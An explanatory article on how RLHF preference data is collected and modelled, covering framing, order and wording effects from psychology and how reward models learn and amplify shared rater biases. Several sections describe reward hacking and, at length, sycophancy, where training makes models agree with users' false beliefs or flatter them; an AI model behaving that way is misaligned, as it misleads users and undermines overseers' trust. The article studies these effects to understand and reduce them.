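# Framing, order and wording effects in human preference data, and what reward models learn from them

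## How human choices become a reward model, and what framing effects are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. In its usual form for language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Psychologists and survey researchers have known for decades that people's choices shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options and the form the answer has to take. Whether these shifts carry over to the trained system depends on how the training uses each choice.

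Reinforcement learning from human feedback exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, and a badly specified one can lead to reward hacking, where the system earns reward through a loophole without achieving the real goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to two groups who independently proposed, in 2011, to infer the goal from comparisons between behaviors. Comparisons are also easier to collect than written examples, since most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

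### One preference pair, step by step

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the current language model generates two answers, A and B. A rater (a person who judges model answers for training data) reads both and picks one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Anthropic's early interface, in which the rater held a conversation with the model and marked a preference on an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B. An even number of points leaves no room for a tie; other developers use five points with a tie in the middle. The developers then reduce the graded answer to a binary label before training, so a slight preference for A and a strong one are recorded the same way.

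That record of two answers and a label is called a preference pair. The label is relative, so answer A may be wrong and still be chosen because answer B is worse. Lambert adds that designing the interface is more art than science, and that researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes to it affect people's behavior.

The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number. It takes in the prompt and one answer and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

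P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Because only differences count, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any prediction.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable, by minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

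−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is about 0.13, and training raises that answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's only slightly. If the model scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and this correction is roughly seven times as strong.

When raters disagree about a pair, the loss converts their share of votes into a gap in scores. If 75 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is lowest when A leads by log(75/25), or about 1.1 points. If 65 choose A, the best lead is about 0.6. The loss has no term for the reason behind a vote. In practice, few pairs get anywhere near 100 ratings, so the reward model has to generalize across thousands of different pairs by finding properties of the text that correlate with winning.

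Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward higher-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the scores become unreliable on text unlike the reward model's training data. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further.

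Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about the penalized objective just described. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal policy satisfies

r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the probability the policy gives the answer and π_ref the probability the starting model gave it. The constant cancels in any difference between two answers. A developer can therefore put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the pairs directly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that direct optimization was almost unused for a long time and has revived mainly in work on language models. For present purposes it changes little, because the labels and the assumption about what they mean are the same.

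### Where human preferences are still used

By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. For mathematics, a developer can build pairs automatically by taking a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. Lambert describes a similar method for instruction following, in which a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g", asks again without that condition, and labels the first poem as chosen. No rater judges these pairs, so rater framing effects cannot enter them. In many other cases, AI feedback replaces people by having another model compare the responses, particularly for teams that cannot afford human data, since even a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000.

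Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and consumer products collect more by showing users two answers side by side or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. For most commercial systems, outsiders therefore cannot find out which question the raters read or how the answers were arranged on the screen.

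The judgments still left to people probably lean toward qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact, or the handling of a contested question. People are least steady when judging these qualities. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF rests on three assumptions: that each person has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many ratings recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions hold reasonably well where one answer is clearly better, but doubt them for ratings of things like political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. Their evidence for this comes largely from experiments much older than language models.

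### The classic experiments

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts or question are presented. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die for certain. In the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

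Each program saves 200 people on average under either description, so a preference that depended only on outcomes would not change. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. People then prefer a sure gain to a gamble on a larger one, but would rather gamble on avoiding a loss than accept a sure one. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, and the word "die" sets it at no deaths.

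The effect has replicated, but at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They found a standardized effect of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect did not differ detectably between online and laboratory participants, or between participants in the United States and abroad. David Mandel objected that the result might be a linguistic artifact, because readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif reran the problem with more precise wording in *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, and still found the effect.

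Changing the kind of response people give can also reverse their preferences, even when the options stay the same. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between two bets in each of several pairs and then, about an hour later, name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One pair set a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) against a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2). These bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Whenever they had chosen the safer bet in a pair, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the other one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one.

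Carelessness does not explain this well. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed themselves. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions and were reminded of their earlier answers. They still put the higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward, while someone choosing has no such starting point. Similarly, some developers collect preference data by asking raters to choose between answers, while others build the pairs from scores that raters give each answer.

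Position can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer asked about it directly. The experimenters found the effect by accident while trying to influence choices with smell.

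The direction of such effects is much less settled than their existence. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, cite supermarket data from California in which shoppers favored the middle rows of a shelf, and report that shoppers in Japan favored the right. In an earlier experiment of Nakajima's, the preferred side seems to have depended on which hand people used. Right-hand users took 62% of items from the right-most row, and left-hand users took 63% from the left-most. It would be unwise to assume that a right-side bias applies to two chatbot answers on a screen. People's denial of position effects may be more transferable, and it implies that a developer cannot find such an effect by asking raters about it.

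The last classic case comes from survey research. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment that asked half of an American sample whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. Klein and colleagues give 62% and 46%, and the two sets of figures are consistent if the higher one excludes the roughly one person in six who had no opinion. In *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz attribute the gap to indifferent people, who will endorse neither forbidding nor allowing. They answer "no" to either question, which counts as opposing the speeches when the question says "allow" and as permitting them when it says "forbid". Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this account, which suggests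 that some respondents may have no settled preference to report.

Klein and colleagues' replications found the gap at about three times its original size, but it was absent from a 1989 American survey, in which 35% would "not allow" a speech by an admitted communist and 34% would "forbid" it. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) tested another wording effect by asking whether a speaker against religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak". Mentioning freedom raised support in the United States but in only four of ten other countries, those where people value freedom most. Raters in different countries may therefore respond differently to the same instruction.

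### What the reward model receives

The reward model's input is the text of the prompt and an answer. It does not include the question the rater was asked, the side of the screen on which each answer appeared, the rating scale, or the item the rater judged just before. A change in judgment caused by any of these is a presentation effect. A response feature is a property of the answer's text, such as its length, confidence or formatting. The reward model can pick up response features directly, but it cannot represent presentation effects as such.

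Presentation effects can still affect the scores. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose the one on the left 60% of the time. If the software shuffles the sides, each answer wins half its comparisons and there is no gap to learn. But if the software always puts a newer model's answer on the left, that answer wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points, and the reward model will learn to reward whatever distinguishes the newer model's prose. The wording of the rating question can also bias the scores, and shuffling will not help because every rater reads the same question. An instruction that emphasizes thoroughness may lead raters to pick longer answers, and the reward model then learns to reward length.

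Where a frame appears therefore matters more than which psychological effect it belongs to. If one answer about surgery mentions a 90% survival rate and a rival answer mentions a 10% death rate, the frame is part of the text. If raters favor the first answer, the reward model can learn to score that kind of phrasing higher, and the policy can learn to write it. Ghafouri and colleagues list both surface wording and presentation order as things a model should not learn from its raters, but the two affect the model in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

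The reward model's input also includes the prompt, so framing there can also affect what the model learns. When users state an opinion and then rate the replies, they may prefer a reply because it agrees with them, and the reward model is trained on both the opinion and the agreement. Lambert credits John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), but it makes long conversations hard to collect, because someone must choose a reply on the spot before each new turn.

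## The view that these effects are noise and average out

Presentation effects never enter the reward model's input, and on one view this is harmless. If the effects push about as many labels toward one answer as toward the other, they are ordinary measurement error, which cancels out with enough labels. Training methods assume a version of this view when they treat each label as a random draw whose odds depend only on the prompt and the two answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, remark that developers sometimes rely on this assumption "unconsciously".

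### From random answers to random positions

The assumption was explicit in the work that first applied human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning at scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors read a short description of the task and then took three to five seconds over each comparison. People working at that speed make slips, and the plain Bradley–Terry model leaves almost no room for them when one clip is far better. At a score difference of 6, it gives the worse clip a 0.25% chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that raters have a constant chance of error, however obvious the choice, and assumed that they answer 10% of comparisons at random:

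P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B))

The modified model keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which caps the loss from a single label at about 3. Under the plain model, a wrong label at a difference of 6 produces a loss of about 6.

Christiano and colleagues' results gave some support for treating human error as mild. On the robotics tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as error-free labels that a program generated from the true reward. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well or slightly worse. The researchers suggested that labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labeling might explain the gap. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), put the mistake rate at 5% to 10%, which mattered little in most games but did real harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

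Later researchers varied the kind of error. The simulated raters in *B-Pref* (2021) could flip their choices at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, or declare a tie when two clips were about equally good. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater in two ways. In one, the rater either judges properly or guesses. In the other, carelessness shrinks every score difference by the same factor. Both move the odds toward 50:50 but never past it, so the rater is still more likely to choose the better answer.

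Pooling many raters is the usual remedy for errors like these. If each rater independently errs 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on about 13% of pairs with 7 raters and about 5% with 15. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%.

Developers rely on shuffling to deal with errors caused by screen layout. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Users picked the top one 86% of the time. Accepting it took a simpler keystroke, but the median user spent six seconds before doing so, which suggests that reflex was not the main cause. The software randomized which model's suggestion went on top, and Chi and colleagues fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with no term for position, to about 11,600 votes. The estimated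 strengths of the ten models spanned only 0.22 points, but the models separated into tiers.

Practice in late 2026 looks much the same. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users compare two AI-written analyses of their own data. The platform assigns the analyses to positions A and B at random, hides the models' names until the user has voted, and pools 2,038 votes from 779 people. When Sun and colleagues estimate which report features are associated with winning, they include a constant for any remaining preference for position A.

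### When a position effect cancels

Suppose that whichever answer appears first gets a bonus b in the log-odds, and write Δ for the true score difference r(A) − r(B). Then

P(A wins when shown first) = σ(Δ + b)

P(A wins when shown second) = σ(Δ − b)

Suppose A is better by one point and the advantage of coming first, b, is 0.8, which is enough for the first of two equal answers to win 69% of the time. A wins 85.8% of comparisons when it comes first and 55.0% when it comes second. If the software shuffles the order, A wins 70.4% overall, compared with 73.1% if position had no effect. The reward model is fitted only to the overall rate, so it learns a difference of about 0.87 instead of 1.

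Shuffling the order preserves the sign of the difference for any value of b. When Δ is zero, the two probabilities are σ(b) and σ(−b), which add up to 1, so equal answers split their comparisons evenly. Raising Δ raises both probabilities, so the better answer wins more than half of its shuffled comparisons, however strongly raters favor the first position. Theoretical work on preference learning often assumes that order does not matter, and random order makes that assumption true of the pooled data even if it is false of every rater.

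Training may only need score differences to have the right sign, even if they are too small. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model does not have to predict choice probabilities accurately, because a developer who wants the best answer only needs the model to rank answers correctly. The size of the scores does matter in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, but shrinking all differences by the same proportion has the same effect as making the penalty somewhat heavier, and developers tune the penalty's weight anyway. With b at 0.8, the shrinkage is close to proportional, at about 14% for small differences and 7% for a difference of 4.

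A larger bonus shrinks differences more. The 86% in Copilot Arena corresponds to a b of about 1.8, which would cut small differences to roughly half their true size. Finding the better of two similar models would then take about four times as many votes as it would without the position effect. Shrinkage can also be uneven. If raters rely heavily on position when comparing tone but hardly at all when comparing factual accuracy, differences in tone shrink more, and the reward model gives tone too little weight when an answer has to balance the two. So a position effect does some harm even under random order, though it does not make the reward model prefer the worse of two answers.

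### What breaks the cancellation

Everything above depends on random assignment. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.5 but always appears second, and the answer shown first gets a bonus of 0.8. The better answer then wins σ(0.5 − 0.8), or 42.6%, of its comparisons, and the reward model scores it lower. This reversal happens whenever the true lead is smaller than the bonus, and collecting more labels in the same way makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

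If one of two equally good systems is always shown first, it gains a false advantage of 0.8, which the reward model learns as a preference for that system's style. Partial shuffling that shows it first in 60% of comparisons still leaves a false advantage of about 0.15. If one answer has a real advantage of 0.5, it still ranks higher as long as it is shown first at least 21% of the time.

Shuffling also cancels the order effect only if the bonus for coming first is the same size for every answer. Raters might often be satisfied by a long first answer and skim the second, but read the second properly when the first is short. In an invented but plausible case, a long answer gains 1.2 in log-odds from coming first and a short one gains 0.4. If the two are equally good, the long answer wins 77% of the time when first and 40% when second. It wins 58% of the time on average, so the reward model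 learns to score it 0.34 higher for its length, even though the order was shuffled perfectly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalize this condition in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks answers by their average value if the errors from hidden context are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. If the distribution differs between answers, the ranking can be wrong.

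In one simulation, the options were numbers between 0 and 1, each with an average value equal to the number itself. Below 0.8 the value never varied. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin flip either doubled the value or reduced it to zero. The learned scores closely followed how often each option would beat the others (its Borda count) rather than its average value. An option at 0.9 wins half of its comparisons and an option at 0.79 wins 89%, so the option with the lower average ranks higher. Ordinary preference learning therefore penalizes an option whose value varies, even when its average is better.

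The last condition is that raters must not share errors that favor the same kind of answer. Position effects can meet this condition even if every rater has the same habit, because shuffling changes which answer benefits. Shuffling does not remove the effect of the question's wording, which favors the same kind of answer each time. The majority vote of 15 raters was wrong on only 5% of pairs because their errors were independent. If a misleading instruction causes the errors, all 15 raters may make the same one.

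Christiano and colleagues' experiments include an early example of a shared influence, although in this case it helped. On a task with a four-legged simulated robot called Ant, human labels clearly outperformed the error-free ones, apparently because the instructions had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". This turned out to be useful guidance for learning to move. A less fortunate phrase in the instructions could presumably also have affected what the robot learned.

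Leaderboards meet these conditions more easily than reward models do. According to Sun, Shen and Ton, each system in one large chatbot arena had been compared more than 26,000 times on average, whereas reward-model training typically compares each answer only once. In reward-model training, errors therefore have to cancel across different pairs that share some feature of the text. A common feature such as length appears in thousands of pairs, but a rare one, such as the way an answer declines to give medical advice, may appear in so few that a few unrepresentative labels can determine its score.

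### Richer models of error

Defenders of the noise view can accept that some error is not random and model that part. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea of adding an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model to Davidson and Beaver in 1977, and researchers now fit such a term to the choices of AI judges, as in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026). In the derivation above, this means estimating b together with the scores. The fitted difference then returns to its full size, and a bonus as large as Copilot Arena's roughly doubles the number of votes required instead of quadrupling it.

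Studies of learning from demonstrations, where a system infers goals from people's actions rather than their choices between options, are somewhat encouraging. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that assumes simple random error. Assuming the wrong kind of error did far more harm than the biases themselves. One simulated person was short-sighted and headed for a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. An observer who assumed only random error would conclude that the person did not much want the larger reward.

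*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Under additional assumptions, however, the error is at most proportional to the mistake, and in the experiments it fell consistently as the model became more accurate. If this carries over to preference comparisons, a developer could gain from correcting the largest known biases even without a complete theory of the rater.

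This is the best form of the noise view, and it is much more plausible than the claim that everything averages out, but it requires more information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, treating this as a weak preference is often reasonable. They object that modelling the variation as random cannot show whether the other 25% reflects real considerations or only the wording and order of the task.

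A statistical model can separate a quality difference Δ from a bias b only if the source of the bias varies in the data. If one system always appears first, the labels depend only on the sum Δ + b, and no statistical method can divide it into quality and position. A developer can solve this by shuffling the order and recording it. But if every rater read the same question, the wording never varies, and no error model can remove its effect from the scores.

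## The view that shared biases are learned and then enlarged

Some researchers doubt that rater errors average out, because most raters share certain influences, such as the wording of the question. They argue that the reward model learns these influences and that training the policy then makes them larger.

### Why more raters do not help

Suppose raters score each answer by its accuracy and warmth, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the question asks which answer is more correct, they weight accuracy at 1 and warmth at 0.2. If it asks which answer they would rather receive, they weight both at 0.6. Answer X is accurate but cold (accuracy 1, warmth 0). Answer Y is warm but mostly wrong (accuracy 0.3, warmth 1).

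| Question | Score of X | Score of Y | Raters choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more correct? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Which would you rather receive? | 0.6 | 0.78 | 54% |

Under the second question, Y wins a majority of 101 raters about 82% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters more than 99% of the time. The raters can all be careful and independent. Adding raters makes Y more certain to win under that question, so a developer who mainly wanted accuracy becomes more certain of the wrong result.

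The bias also affects other answers, because over thousands of comparisons the reward model learns how much weight raters give to warmth and accuracy. Under the first question, an answer needs five extra points of warmth to make up for one lost point of accuracy. Under the second, it needs only one, so the policy can raise its score by trading accuracy for warmth in answers no rater has seen.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a human preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left the models' signal largely intact, while reversing them on the closest pairs nearly eliminated it. A shared influence is likely to do most of its damage on close pairs, where a small push can change which response is preferred. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and a real wording effect would reverse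 only some of them.

### How a small lead grows

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the policy can exploit such a bias, but usually leaves room for it to grow. Rearranging the earlier equation for the ideal policy gives

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty (β in the earlier equation). Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(score difference / τ).

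Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises a policy's rate of flattery from 50% to 88%, or from 10% to 45%. With τ at 1, the rate would rise only from 50% to 55%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the answers are otherwise equal, the highest-scoring of four is flattering unless all four are plain, so the rate rises from 50% to 94%.

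The same multiplication applies to real differences in quality. If a correction earns 0.5 for accuracy and a flattering answer earns 0.2 for flattery, the correction leads by 0.3, and training with τ at 0.1 raises its share from half to 95%. A small bias determines which answer training favors only where the answers are otherwise close, but this happens often because many prompts have several good answers.

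Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) study a bias of this kind in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, they found that raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to more typical text, meaning text to which a language model without fine-tuning assigns higher probability. If α is the weight of this preference, the ideal policy raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/τ and rescales them to sum to 1. With α at 0.2 and τ at 0.1, the power is 3, so two equally good jokes that the starting model produced 60% and 40% of the time would appear 77% and 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one reason trained models keep repeating the same few jokes.

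Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the language model used to measure typicality. These numbers cannot go directly into the formula, because they are based on probability per token (roughly, per word fragment), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Researchers have also measured biases toward length, formatting and flattery, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training magnifies such biases in the data.

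### When training makes a model more agreeable

Researchers have worked out this mechanism in most detail for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it, and derive the condition under which training makes agreement more common.

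Training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/τ), with each answer weighted by how often the starting model would write it, is higher among the agreeing answers than among the others. If training is very light, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough. The change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, so if a model almost never endorses false beliefs, training has little agreement to enlarge.

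Shapira and colleagues connect the scores to the raters by averaging the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. If the model fits only approximately, a positive average guarantees that this difference is positive only when the average is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

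Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average score gap between agreement and correction is negative. Suppose that four in five agreeing answers are harmless, and that raters prefer these to a correction 65% of the time. The rest are dangerous, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 52% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.42, because the log-odds for the dangerous answers are so far below zero. Very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training, with τ at 0.1, would make a policy that had agreed half the time agree more than 99% of the time, since it would drop the dangerous answers and concentrate on the harmless ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of change can reverse in this way as training gets stronger, so the average score gap is an unreliable guide to heavily trained models.

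Balancing the prompts does not remove the bias toward agreeing with the user. Raters may favor agreement both with a user who calls climate change a hoax and with one who exaggerates it, so a dataset with equal numbers of each would still train the reward model to score agreement highly.

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) had already reported that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this happens because agreement can seem kinder and because some raters share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, the arrangement Schulman questioned.

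Their experiments used factual questions to which the user added a mistaken guess or, after the model had answered, an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. After reinforcement learning, that language model also agreed with mistaken users more often than before.

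These results support the claim that training enlarges a bias already present in the scores. They are weaker evidence of where the bias came from, because the experiments began with finished reward models and did not measure any raters. Only the proof connects rater bias to the score gap. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging or confident prose. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The correction scored higher on most prompts, so the raters behind these models did not always reward agreement.

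The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = τ log(average of exp(r/τ) among agreeing answers / average among correcting answers)

If the result is negative, λ is zero. In the flattery example, where every flattering answer scores 0.2 too high, λ is 0.2 and the policy stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more agreeable than the starting model, the corrected policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A starting model that already agrees too often will continue to do so.

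They did not test the penalty. Using it requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief and having a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single value for all prompts. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

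### Tired and distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to working conditions. Raters often work for the same vendor, under the same pressure, and may read the same distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice.

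If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the pooled share rises by f × δ however many raters there are. For example, if f were 20% and δ were 15 percentage points, the comforting answer would win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. With τ at 0.1, a policy would go from writing such answers half the time to writing them 77% of the time.

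Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which is a separate problem. In another of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the pooled result less precise but does not bias it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that almost none of this has direct support yet. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and nobody has shown that such strain changes how people rank answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to disturbing content, but testing it requires records that only developers and their vendors hold. They have also planned a pilot study on three public versions of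 one model. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but could not show that raters' distress had caused any difference in style.

A related task provides a little evidence about ordinary fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, with a clear trend for two of the three. A rater with the same habit who was comparing pairs would keep choosing the same side of the screen, and shuffling the answers' positions would cancel that bias. A reward model can learn a bias from fatigue only if tired raters rely on some feature of the text, such as which answer is longer. The study cannot show whether they do, because its participants labeled single texts instead of comparing answers.

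### Bias or preference

A tendency that most raters share may reflect what people want. Familiar wording may be easier to read, and a warm answer may be better for someone in distress. The developer of a support service might deliberately ask raters which answer they would rather receive. The labels look the same whether raters made a mistake or expressed a preference, so calling a tendency a bias requires a standard from outside the data.

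For factual questions, the truth provides a standard, though the boundary is not always clear even there. In one prompt, Shapira and colleagues asked the model for its favorite color and suggested blue, and agreeing with that does no obvious harm. Warmth, tone and formatting have no comparable standard.

One reply is that training can distort even a genuine preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, a 51% majority for one answer leads the ideal policy to give that answer every time. With the usual penalty, the policy is guaranteed to reproduce the raters' shares only if τ is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. They propose a penalty that rewards variety. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter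 model, it brought the policy's choices closer to the reward model's but did not make them match.

Whether a policy should reproduce those shares depends on what produced them. If everyone slightly prefers the warmer answer, a policy that gives it 88% of the time serves people better than one that gives it 55% of the time. If 55% of people want warmth and 45% find it grating, then 88% of the time the first policy gives that 45% an answer they dislike. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same gap of 0.2 in both cases, and would also do so if raters formed a view only because the task required one.

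## The view that there is often no settled preference to recover

Calling a rater's choice biased assumes that some other choice would have been unbiased. Some researchers doubt that such a choice always exists. A person comparing two condolence messages may have no preference between them until asked, and may then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. In that case, adding raters or using a better statistical model cannot recover the person's original preference, because there was none.

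### Opinions formed while answering

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked Americans the same policy questions two years apart, about 13 in 20 took the same side both times. Coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. People's first answers predicted their third as well as their second answers did, whereas if people had been changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better. This pattern fits a population in which some people hold fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random, giving what Converse called non-attitudes. An agreement rate of 13 in 20 would then mean that only about 30% hold fixed opinions.

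Non-attitudes do not always produce random answers. With "forbid" and "allow", the side that indifferent people appeared to support depended on the wording. If people without an opinion did answer at random, the harm to a reward model would be limited. Suppose half the raters have no preference and flip a coin, while 80% of the others choose answer A. A then wins 65% of comparisons, and its lead in log-odds falls from 1.4 to 0.6, which is arguably fair if half the raters do not care.

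Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much variation vague questions and answer categories would produce, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in survey answers to them. On this account, people do have stable attitudes that surveys measure badly.

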